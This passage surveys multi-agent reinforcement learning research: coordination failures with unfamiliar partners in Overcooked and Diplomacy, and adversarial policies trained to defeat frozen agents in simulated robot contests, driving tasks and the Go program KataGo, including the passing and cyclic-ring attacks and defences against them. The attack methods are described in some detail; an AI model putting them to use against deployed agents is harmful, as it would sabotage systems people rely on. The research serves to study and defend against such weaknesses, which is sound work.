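Carroll and colleagues raised another possible explanation. The imitation model behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, so an agent trained with it sees a wider variety of situations, which could have helped even if the model did not resemble people. The team thought this unlikely, partly because a planning program showed the same weakness. The planner computed a new joint plan after every step, so it did not depend on having seen a position before, but its plans assumed an optimal partner and it did badly when the partner was slower.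 The team still thought that training on a sufficiently wide set of states might recover most of the loss, and suggested training one agent on arbitrary kitchens.

### Unfamiliar states

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tested the alternative, starting with a game in which partners can form conventions but don't need them. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has two bulbs, one with an odd number and one with an even number, and the pet determines which lights up. Bob sees the lit bulb and guesses the pet. He can always succeed by checking whether the number is odd or even, whichever button Alice prefers. Self-play pairs still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs of his own Alice's favourite buttons. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

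For Overcooked, they trained ten agents per kitchen and repeatedly let every pair play together. They saved every tenth state from these games as a starting point for further self-play. Agents therefore practised in situations that arose in games between unfamiliar partners, but never trained with an unfamiliar partner. The table gives scores with the training partner and with the other nine agents, and the proportional loss that Lanctot and colleagues used for laser tag.

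| Kitchen | Self-play: together | apart | loss | With saved states: together | apart | loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 1% | 259 | 255 | 2% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0% | 277 | 276 | 0% |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 55% | 269 | 198 | 26% |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 31% | 200 | 193 | 4% |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 64% | 184 | 140 | 24% |

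Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from poor coverage of states rather than conflicting conventions. This is convincing for Forced Coordination. In the ring and Counter Circuit, the agents still lose about a quarter of their score, and the experiment cannot show whether this remaining loss comes from conventions or from states the agents had not practised. The test was also favourable because the saved states came from games with the same group of partners that the agents later faced. Sharing a pool of starting states may even have made their habits more alike.

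The two explanations overlap in Overcooked, where both players can see the kitchen. If one agent always walks clockwise and its partner anticlockwise, their different conventions put both of them in states they have never practised. But an agent that had practised those states could see which way its partner was walking and follow, without knowing the convention in advance.

This solution fails when some information is hidden. Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens in which, for instance, only one cook can see the recipe and can press a button to show it to the other for a small penalty. Self-play agents avoided the penalty by inventing signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. They scored 154 with their training partners and −55 with strangers, who delivered the wrong dishes. Practice from saved states raised the score with strangers only to −17. Other-Play reached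 4, and fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a population of self-play agents from different stages of their training, reached 46. None of the four methods did well in a second group of kitchens, where no fixed policy could succeed with every partner and the cooks had to agree on signals during the game by watching which deliveries earned points.

### Training in many kitchens

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha, Carvalho and colleagues ran a version of the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had suggested. They trained agents only by self-play, but in constantly changing environments.

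The first test was a grid with two green squares, where two agents score only if they stand on different ones. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both players, and self-play agents settle on an arbitrary assignment, such as red going up and blue going down. The new method moved the players and the green squares at random in every training episode and left out the fixed version. When its agents played the fixed version with partners they had not trained with, they scored 0.931, compared with 0.955 for a partner that always responded perfectly. One plausible reason is that in most random arrangements one assignment requires less travel than the other, so the agents can learn a rule that separate training runs share.

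For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce about 10^17 solvable kitchens, and trained every method for 3 billion steps. They excluded the original five kitchens when training agents on generated ones. In those five kitchens, the agents trained on generated kitchens did better with partners from other training runs than agents trained specifically for those five by self-play, fictitious co-play or E3T. E3T is a form of self-play that adds randomness to the partner's actions and learns to predict them. In 100 new kitchens, agents trained by fictitious co-play or E3T scored 0.

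The scores of 0 show that practice with varied partners does not prepare an agent for a new kitchen. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar lack of transfer between types of disturbance. In its 82,620 experiments, policies that tolerated noise in every agent's actions could still fail when one agent's observations were noisy. Jha and colleagues found that training their agents for 100 million extra steps in one kitchen improved coordination there but worsened it in new kitchens.

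Eighty people then played in the two hardest of the original kitchens, the ring and Counter Circuit. The agents trained on many kitchens scored higher than fictitious co-play but lower than E3T, which had trained in the kitchens used for the test. People still rated the agents trained on many kitchens as more adaptable and less frustrating than E3T. They also collided with their partners least often, though they may have lost some points by getting out of people's way.

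The 2025 experiments suggest that agents in the original Overcooked kitchens fail together mainly because they reach unfamiliar states. Both interventions exposed agents to more situations without adding a new training partner, and both raised scores with unfamiliar partners. Conflicting conventions matter much more when one player has information that another lacks, as in Hanabi and the redesigned kitchens.

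When agents play with people, the cause of failure is less clear. Gessler and colleagues tried the agents that Carroll and colleagues had made available online, and found that they could stall in Cramped Room when a person left plates on several counters. Agents from separate self-play runs perform almost as well when paired with each other in that kitchen, so the stalling seems to come from unfamiliar states that cross-play had missed. The agent trained with a human model also had trouble. But people also follow conventions. In a study with 25 people in the ring kitchen, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that 2,349 of the 5,000 observations its agent encountered pointed to one particular convention with a probability above one half.

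People may also want something that the score does not measure. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. An agent trained by fictitious co-play added onions anyway, which made a soup that was not on order. Its training partners had all tried to maximise the score, so it had never trained with one that had such a preference.

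### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy shows how much the number of players can change what self-play achieves. In the full game, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by holding 18 of them. All players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can support an attack by another player's unit, and players usually need this help to make progress. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to cooperate through their moves.

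*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DORA, an agent trained entirely by self-play. A player may have more than 10^20 possible actions in a turn, so one network proposes a manageable set for each player. DORA then approximates an equilibrium among these actions and trains its networks on the result. It also searches for new actions that do well against the current equilibrium, as the double oracle algorithm does.

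The team first applied this to a two-player version, France against Austria. Leading human players of this version could practise against DORA as much as they liked before the official games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, which is considered the harder side. Its overall average, corrected for luck, was 78%.

Theory gives a reason to expect this, because an equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game is safe against any opponent. But DORA only approximates such a policy. When the team held DORA fixed and trained another agent to beat it, that agent won 90.5% of games. A simpler attack won 77.0%, so the team would have underestimated the weakness if they had used only that attack.

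Full Diplomacy is also zero-sum across all seven players, but the guarantee does not extend to it. With three or more players, some can gain together at another's expense, but they may have to coordinate to do so. Suppose A and B can each attack C from the north or the south. If they choose the same side, each takes 1 point from C. Otherwise nothing happens, so the three scores always add up to 0. "Both north" and "both south" are equilibria, but if A follows one and B the other, the attack fails. Support orders in Diplomacy are similar, because an order to support an attack is useless unless it matches the attack exactly.

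Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA again on the seven-player game and played one copy of each agent against six copies of another. An agent as good as the other six would score about 14.3%. SearchBot, one of the opponents, plans its moves with networks trained on human games. The team also trained a human-initialised agent, which learned from human games before reinforcement learning and kept using human-like proposals for its moves.

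| One agent | Six copies of | Score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-initialised agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-initialised agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-initialised agent | 2.2% |

These results don't fit a single ranking by strength. A lone SearchBot did very badly against six copies of DORA, yet DORA scored below an equal share when it played alone against six SearchBots. DORA also did badly against copies of an agent trained by the same method in a separate run. It did better, scoring 22.8%, against six copies of DipNet, a weaker agent that imitates people.

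Bakhtin and colleagues attribute the pattern to incompatible equilibria, meaning that each training run arrives at a way of playing in which outsiders cannot compete. The Overcooked experiments suggest another possible cause, unfamiliar states, and the scores do not separate the two. The two-player result is some evidence against unfamiliar states, because DORA still won even though human opponents surely took it into unfamiliar positions there too. However, the two-player game has fewer sides to keep track of, so the comparison isn't exact.

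### Learning the human conventions

If payoffs do not determine the convention, an agent that has to play with people needs information about what people do. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained a policy τ to imitate human games and penalised their new agent, Diplodocus, for departing from it. On each turn, the planning procedure looks for a policy π that does well on

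expected payoff − λ × D(π, τ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities in π are from those in τ. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose two plans of attack have the same expected payoff and people choose the first 90% of the time. Once the procedure has converged, the agent also chooses the first plan 90% of the time, for any positive λ. If the second plan's expected payoff were 0.01 higher, an agent with λ = 0.1 would still choose the first about 89% of the time, while one with λ = 0.0001 would almost always choose the second. The agent therefore follows human habits when payoffs are equal, and λ determines how large a payoff difference must be to override those habits.

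During planning, the procedure draws each player's λ at random from a range of values to model people who stick to human habits to different degrees. Diplodocus then chooses its own moves with a low λ, so it plans for human-like behaviour from the others while mostly pursuing its own payoff.

Sixty-two people played anonymously in a tournament of 200 games, each with six people and one agent. Two versions of Diplodocus, trained with different ranges of λ, had average scores of 27% and 26% over 50 games each. They ranked first and third by Elo among the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. An agent trained as a best response to the imitation policy averaged 23% and ranked sixth.

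The agents' standard errors were 3 to 4 percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues accept that the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than the best-response agent. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. But three expert players, who judged the games without knowing the agents' identities, each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, and each also picked a version of Diplodocus as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

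Starting from human play was not enough without the penalty. Another agent began with networks trained to imitate human games and then learned by ordinary self-play, and its moves became less human as training went on. In games with a mixed population of earlier agents, its average score was 15%, compared with 13% for DORA and 28% to 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus.

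## Simulated robot contests: opponents trained to make one agent fail

The agent that won 90.5% of its two-player Diplomacy games against DORA was trained only to beat DORA, which stayed fixed. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced this kind of attack in contests between simulated robots. In one contest, a blocker tries to stop a runner from reaching a finish line. The adversary, playing the blocker, wins 86% of the time without ever standing up.

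### The fixed victim

Most earlier attacks on reinforcement learning agents made small changes to the images the agents received. Gleave and colleagues point out that a real attacker can rarely do this. A pedestrian can affect what a self-driving car's camera records by stepping into the road, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. Gleave and colleagues therefore let the attacker affect what the victim observes only by acting in the game.

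The attacker can play unlimited practice games against the victim. It sees the victim's actions but has no access to its network weights. The victim does not learn during the attack. The researchers consider this realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

With the victim fixed, the two-player game becomes a one-player learning problem. Let π(b | s) be the probability that the victim takes action b in state s, and let P(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that the next state is s′ if the adversary takes action a and the victim takes action b. For the adversary, the probability of reaching s′ after taking action a is

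P′(s′ | s, a) = sum over b of π(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b).

The victim's behaviour is now a fixed part of the environment, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can look for a best response to it. The learning problem also stays the same throughout training, whereas in self-play it changes every time the opponent improves.

### Winning from the ground

Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that Trapit Bansal and colleagues had trained and published in 2018. The contests take place in a physics simulator, where each agent observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints.

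- In Kick and Defend, one humanoid robot takes a penalty kick and another keeps goal.
- In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it.
- In Sumo Humans, two humanoids meet in a round arena, and a player wins by still standing after the other has fallen.
- Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots.

The victims had trained in pairs by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million steps, with each agent facing randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. The team trained the adversaries with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method, using a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or tie. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores. For each victim, the team trained five adversaries from different random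 seeds and kept the best.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker wins 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The adversary lies on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. The adversary in Kick and Defend never stands up either.

In Sumo Humans, the adversary cannot lie down because a player who falls loses at once, so it learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the arena. One of the three victims fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponent did. The team had also changed the rules so that a player who fell before any contact lost. The victims had trained under the original rule, which made such a fall a tie, so they had been penalised less for falling on their own. In Sumo Ants, the adversaries did poorly.

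### Why the runner falls

An opponent's strange behavior alone does not explain the victims' failures in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo contests. Gleave and colleagues tested one opponent that moved at random and another that applied no force to its joints, and both won less than 1% of games in those contests. In Kick and Defend they won as often as 30% to 50% of the time, so part of the adversary's success there may not depend on anything specific to the adversary.

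The most informative test masked the victim by replacing the opponent's real position in its input with a constant, typical starting position. The masked runner won 99% of its games against the same adversary, but masking hurt it against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. The runner is therefore physically able to reach the line against the adversary, and it falls because of how its network reacts to the adversary's posture, not because the adversary gets in its way.

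These results form a cycle. The original runner beats the normal blocker in 53% of games, the normal blocker beats the masked runner in 78%, the masked runner beats the adversary in 99%, and the adversary beats the original runner in 86%. Gleave and colleagues had expected such contests to be transitive, since professional footballers and sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs. They also note that an ideal decision-maker never expects to do worse with more information, because it can ignore whatever does not help, but the runner's network had not learned to ignore the adversary.

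The team also recorded the victims' activations, the values that a network's internal units take as it processes an observation. They fitted a statistical model to the victims' activations against a normal opponent, then used it to measure how probable their activations were against other opponents. Activations were least probable against the adversary. They were only slightly more probable against the random opponent, which almost never won outside Kick and Defend. In Sumo Humans, some normal opponents produced activations as improbable as the random opponent did. Unusual activations are therefore not enough to make a victim lose.

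Gleave and colleagues suspected that a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of the numbers the victim observes. An opponent's joint positions take up 24 of these numbers in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants, where the attack worked much less well. This comparison is weak evidence, since the four-legged Ants are presumably also harder to topple than the two-legged Humans.

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, isolate the effect of extra inputs more cleanly. In their version of Simple Push, a game with two moving agents and two landmarks, only the defender knows which landmark is the target. The aggressor tries to get close to the target and keep the defender away from it. The original attack failed in this game. They then let the agents send each other messages that had no effect on movement or reward, so an optimal player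 would ignore them. The attack still failed with 10 possible messages but succeeded with 50 or 100, because the adversary could use them to confuse the victim.

### The difference from losing a training partner

Gleave and colleagues distinguish their result from the laser tag losses, where nobody had trained the new players to make the agents fail. They argue that their victim agents do not depend on a training partner, because these agents beat a range of opponents and fail only against one trained to exploit them.

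The evidence for this distinction varies between contests. You Shall Not Pass had only one pair of agents available, so the normal blocker was the runner's own training partner, and the only other non-adversarial opponents were random or motionless. Sumo Humans had three victims to test against each other, but at least one normal opponent beat the second victim in more than 62% of games, so that victim was not clearly strong against unfamiliar opponents. The masking test is better evidence that the runner's losses are not explained just by the absence of its training partner, because the runner does far better against this adversary when the adversary is hidden from it.

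The attack also shows that the victims and their training opponents had not reached a Nash equilibrium. They may have reached a local one, in which neither player can gain by making a small change to its policy. A blocker that can already stand and tackle would probably lose more games at first if it started lying down, so gradual improvement would not lead it to that strategy. The adversary started from a random network, so it had no standing or tackling behavior to unlearn.

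### Retraining against the adversary

Gleave and colleagues tried to fix this weakness by training the runner against the adversary that had beaten it. The adversary's win rate fell to about 10%, but the runner lost its skill against the normal blocker. A second version, trained against both opponents with one chosen at random before each game, kept more of that skill. The normal blocker still won 57% of games against it, about ten percentage points more than against the original runner.

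Both retrained versions of the runner remained vulnerable to new attacks. When the team froze them and trained fresh adversaries, these won at least as often as the first adversary had, and they could also beat the original runner. The new adversaries lay on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the first had never touched it. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that retraining protects against attacks that rely on confusing the victim, and that more retraining might help.

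This is also why a defence needs testing against a new adversary. Czempin and Gleave point out that Wenbo Guo and colleagues, in a 2021 study, retrained victims on a strong attack and found them robust to weaker ones, but never attacked the retrained victims directly. Under that test, the runner that trained against both opponents would have looked mostly repaired.

### Training against a population

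Czempin and Gleave suspected that retraining fails because the victim faces too few kinds of adversary. Their defence trains one agent against n opponents at once. The opponents have the same design and goal and differ only in their random seeds. Training alternates between improving the agent against all of them and improving each of them against the agent. Every opponent trains for as many steps as the agent, so the defence takes n + 1 times as many training steps as training the agent alone.

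The tests used Simple Push with messages and a version of laser tag made zero-sum by taking a point from the tagged player. Victims trained for 25 million steps and adversaries for up to 50 million.

In laser tag, the average adversary needed fewer than 15 million training steps to outperform a victim trained by self-play, and almost twice as many to outperform one trained with 80 opponents. Using 80 opponents increased the defender's total training 81-fold, from 25 million steps to about 2 billion. Results for populations of 20, 40 and 60 opponents fell in between, with smaller gains as the population grew.

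With continued training, the average adversary eventually beat the population-trained victims. Against self-play victims, the average adversary got worse after about 20 million steps, so those victims seemed more robust to a long attack. Czempin and Gleave suspect that the attackers' training had become unstable. The self-play victims also varied widely, and some were hard to attack even without a defence. Population training made victims more consistent, which may matter to a developer who can deploy only one.

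The defence worked better in Simple Push, where training against two opponents was as effective as training against 16. An adversary needed at least as many training steps as the victim to gain an advantage, and even with twice as many the advantage was small. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed may depend on how many broad strategies a game allows, and Simple Push has only a handful. If it depended on the number of possible states instead, the defence would quickly require too much computation.

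These results also qualify the success of deep cognitive hierarchies in the earlier laser tag experiments. There, training against a range of opponents removed most of the performance loss that appeared when agents from separate runs played each other. Czempin and Gleave's population training only delayed an adversary trained to beat a specific agent, though the methods and scoring rules differ.

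### Were the victims too weak?

Wang and colleagues describe the victims in the robot contests as subhuman, and note that an adversary there can often win by causing small changes in the victim's actions. This is a serious limitation of the contests. A running humanoid is always close to falling, so one bad step can lose the game, and an agent that has barely learned to run might fall for many reasons.

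But the runner reached the line in 99% of games when it could not see the adversary, so it had the skill to win. The experiments cannot show whether more training would have removed the weakness. Wang and colleagues later beat KataGo with the same approach, so superhuman strength does not rule out such failures.

The size of the original effect is less certain than its existence. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, reran the attack as a baseline and reported win rates of 51% in You Shall Not Pass, barely above the normal blocker's 47%, and 37% in Sumo Humans. Gleave and colleagues reported the best of five adversaries, which may explain part of the gap. The rerun suggests that a single attempt may not find a victim's weakness.

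### Stronger attacks

Jiang and colleagues improve the attack by changing the adversary's reward. In the original attack, the reward comes only at the end of a game and is the same for every victim. They use GPT-4o, a language model, to write four candidate reward functions. They then train an adversary briefly with each one. GPT-4o chooses the best candidate from the training results and uses it to write four more, and four rounds of this process were enough. The reward for Sumo Humans, for example, includes points for staying upright and destabilising the opponent.

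They then look for critical states, in which a random action by the victim does the most damage to its result. In these states, the adversary gets an extra reward when small changes in the victim's observations lead to large changes in its actions. The table gives the adversary's success rates in the three humanoid contests and three driving tasks.

| Task | Original reward | Reward written by GPT-4o | With critical states |
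|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 80% | 85% |
| Sumo Humans | 37% | 60% | 65% |
| Kick and Defend | 68% | 87% | 91% |
| Merging onto a highway | 33% | 53% | 60% |
| Leaving a highway | 28% | 51% | 55% |
| Meeting a car that cuts in | 27% | 51% | 54% |

Most of the gain comes from the new rewards. In Sumo Humans, some of it may come from better wrestling rather than from exploiting one victim's weakness, because staying upright helps against any opponent. Forcing the victim to act randomly in the critical states raised its failure rate in Sumo Humans from 65% to 88%, while the same number of random actions at other times raised it only to 68%. A policy can therefore be fairly tolerant of errors on average and still depend heavily on its actions in a few states.

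An adversary can make a victim fail without being its opponent. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders that shared the victims' surroundings but took no direct part in their task. They rewarded the bystanders when the victims took damage or were delayed in their task. The victims' win rates fell by 87% to 96% on four small StarCraft II battle maps, by 80% in a highway scenario and by 40% at an intersection. Gleave and colleagues had avoided driving because even an optimal driver may be exploitable when driving depends on cooperation.

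In fully cooperative games, an adversary rewarded for lowering the shared score can simply refuse to do its part, which reveals nothing about the victim's policy. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) uses a method designed to prevent this self-sabotage. In the Overcooked kitchen Cramped Room, a self-play agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with an adversary trained this way. Gessler and colleagues had found almost no loss in this kitchen when they paired agents from separate self-play runs, so such cross-play can miss a weakness that a trained adversary finds.

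### When the attack fails

Researchers also use frozen-victim attacks to compare training methods. In *FightLadder* (2024), a set of fighting games, agents trained in two-player games were mostly harder to exploit than an agent trained in single-player mode. But an adversary trained with PPO still learned to beat the strongest agent from every method, including PSRO, more than half the time.

An agent's strength against other agents is a poor guide to how it will do in this test. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) compared four training methods in a simple fighting game. All four produced agents that won roughly 85% to 95% of games against a random player. One method, EMAgnet, keeps a policy close to an average of its own recent versions. Its agents beat those from two versions of PPO, but dedicated adversaries exploited them more consistently than they exploited agents from any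 other method. The researchers tuned the methods only lightly, so this does not establish which is best.

Some agents resist adversaries trained against them. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (2022) trained adversaries against its agents in six two-player video games, and the adversaries gained no advantage in five of them. In at least one of these games, almost every training method did about as well, so the result there partly reflects how easy the game is.

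An attack may also fail because the attacker is poor. *DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025) combines fictitious play with diffusion policies, which produce an action by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. Such a policy can represent several very different good actions, such as overtaking on either side, while many standard policies favour a single one. In a racing game with up to five unfamiliar cars, the DiffFP agent crashed in 4 of 20 trials, compared with 11 of 20 for another diffusion method. It also had the lowest measured exploitability.

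However, two standard algorithms in the same racing experiment also reached apparently stable, low exploitability. One drove in circles without making progress, and the other often left the track. Exploitability is measured using a newly learned best response, so if the learner cannot drive well, it gains little and the agent looks hard to exploit.

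## KataGo: how weak players beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo, an open-source program, is a much harder target than the simulated robots. Wang and colleagues chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. As in the robot contests, they trained an adversary against a fixed copy of the victim. They found two ways to win, one that gets KataGo to end the game too early and one that captures a large ring of its stones.

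### The rules of Go

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and takes it off the board.

A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it. This usually requires two eyes, which are separate empty spaces inside the group. The opponent would have to fill both, but cannot fill either one first because a stone placed there would have no liberties. A group that can neither make two eyes nor escape is dead. Players often leave dead stones on the board because both sides know the stones could be captured.

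A player can also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores the points their stones occupy or surround. Before scoring, people agree which stones are dead and remove them, but computer programs usually play under Tromp-Taylor rules, which treat every stone still on the board as alive. Under these rules, an empty area that touches stones of both colours counts for neither player.

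### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. One, often called the policy network, gives a probability for each possible next move. The other, often called the value network, estimates the chance of winning from the current position.

KataGo combines them in a tree search. Starting from the current position, it follows one sequence of moves until it reaches a position it has not examined, evaluates that position with the value network, and adds it to the tree. Each repetition is called a visit. On its own turns in the sequence, KataGo picks the move with the highest

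average value + α × p × √(N − 1) / (1 + n),

where p is the policy network's probability for the move, n is the number of visits the move has had, N is the number of visits to the current position, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The second favours moves that the policy network recommends but the search has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns, KataGo uses the same rule in reverse to pick the move that is worst for itself. After the last visit, it tends to play the move with the most visits.

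The search can therefore miss a good move that has a low policy probability. Suppose α is 1 and the best move has a probability of 0.0001. After 1,600 visits, the second term adds only 0.004 to the move's score, too little to make up for an estimated value one percentage point lower than another move's. If the move were still untried after ten million visits, the term would add about 0.32, so the search would have tried it long before then. Errors in the value network are harder to correct, because the search relies on the same network to evaluate positions further down the tree, unless it reaches the end of a game, where the true result is known.

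KataGo trains by self-play. Its policy network learns to predict what the search will choose, and its value network learns to predict who wins. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor. They estimate that it plays like a top-100 European player without search and better than any human with more than 128 search visits a move. The first estimate is based on a slightly earlier version's rank among human players on an online Go server. The second links Elo ratings across several programs, which assumes that strength is transitive. However, an early KataGo had already beaten ELF OpenGo, an older program that won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30.

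### Training the adversary

The adversary can query KataGo's network on any position but has no access to its weights. It trains on games against KataGo and learns only from its own turns, because it is meant to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

Wang and colleagues modified tree search to predict KataGo's replies with KataGo's policy network instead of the adversary's own. On the adversary's turns, the search uses nearly the same formula as KataGo's. On KataGo's turns, it samples a reply from the probabilities KataGo's network returns, so it considers moves KataGo is likely to make, including bad ones. These predictions are accurate when KataGo plays without search. A slower version also runs KataGo's search on each of KataGo's turns in the search, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses.

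The adversary started from a random network, so it would have lost almost every game against the full-strength program and learned little from the results. The researchers therefore used a curriculum in which the adversary first played an early snapshot from KataGo's training, then moved to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold, at first 50% and later 75%. For the second attack, after the adversary reached the latest snapshot, the curriculum increased KataGo's search from one visit per move to 131,072. The adversary was trained with KataGo's own method, which includes side tasks such as predicting which player will own each point, so it could learn something even from games it lost. The adversary's network is small, needing about one forty-eighth as much computation per position as KataGo's.

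### The passing attack

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It secures one corner and leaves KataGo most of the board, with some stray stones of its own inside KataGo's territory. When KataGo passes, the adversary also passes, which ends the game. Because the stray stones are still on the board, the empty areas around them count for neither player, and the adversary wins with its corner.

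In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move away from losing by about 86. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly, so a neural network can evaluate these positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo evaluated them wrongly because they differed greatly from the positions in its self-play games.

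Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, object that this attack depends on unusual scoring. Players normally capture all the dead stones before applying Tromp-Taylor rules, in which case KataGo would win.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. Its training games used a variety of rules, all with automatic scoring, and the network received the current rules as an input. The match rules were at least as common in training as any others. The researchers had also switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass the way human players do. The objection is a good reason not to read the result as a failure at Go as people play it. But automatic scoring determined KataGo's payoffs in training, so the attack does show that this training had not taught it when to pass.

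A little search by KataGo largely stopped the attack. Even when the adversary used the slower search that simulates KataGo's own, its win rate fell from 88% when KataGo used 8 visits per move to 8% at 16 visits. Without search, KataGo could also lose to far cruder opponents. A snapshot from about a quarter of the way through its training lost every game to a program that played random legal moves and passed when passing would win.

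The researchers then wrote a patch by hand that prevents KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves are inside territory it would keep even if it passed on every turn. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The patched program won about 46% of its games against the original, so it was nearly as strong. But it had a new weakness. In some positions, whichever player moves first in a certain area loses stones there, so both should leave it alone. Another adversary learned to set up these positions, and the patched KataGo, unable to pass, had to play there and lose stones.

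### The cyclic attack

When Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program, the new adversary took longer to train, but its attack was much stronger. The adversary won all 1,048 games against patched KataGo without search and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move. It also beat the original KataGo, so the attack does not depend on the patch.

| Visits per move by original KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate |
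|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games, the adversary's true win rate against KataGo at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. At that setting, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used 600 visits a move throughout. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computation as KataGo, won 94% of its games against patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

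An expert player on the team analysed one game in detail. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits a move.

- **Before move 10:** The adversary opens badly, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning rises above 90%.
- **Move 20:** The adversary starts a small, square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group is dead. Elsewhere, the adversary plays near the edge and leaves the centre to KataGo.
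- **Move 74:** The adversary begins to surround the stones that KataGo has placed around the small group. Over more than 100 moves, KataGo's stones join up into a ring, with the small group inside and more of the adversary's stones outside.
- **Move 189:** The adversary closes the last way out. Until then, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that even someone who had played for a few months might have found.

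The game continues for another 109 moves, but KataGo cannot make up the loss. In games like this, its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often just one move before the capture.

The adversary depends almost entirely on this capture. *Cyclic attack*, a collection of game records from FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team worked, includes eight games at ten million visits. The adversary won six by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5.

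The adversary gradually learned to target rings. About 40% of the way through its training, it was beating KataGo when KataGo played without search by capturing large groups that had few liberties, most of which were not rings. It switched mainly to rings around the halfway point. It learned only near the end of training to prepare the capture far enough ahead to beat KataGo consistently when KataGo used search.

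### Why a ring confuses the network

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, suggests an explanation in a comment on the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional. Each layer updates a point using information from that point and its immediate neighbours, so information about a distant liberty has to travel from stone to stone over many layers. A simple way to count liberties would be for each stone to add its own to the total from one side and pass the sum to the other.

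This works for a line of stones, with or without branches, because each liberty reaches each stone by only one route. In a ring, the total can circle back to where it started. A ring with 5 liberties might then seem to have 10 after a second lap and 15 after a third, which would make it look safe to ignore.

Wu's evidence is that the misjudgement usually disappears when he edits a position to break the ring, even if the group inside remains surrounded. The essay's author doubted that this was the whole explanation, since KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu answered that those problems contain no large ring, so they support his explanation. He is more than 70% confident in it.

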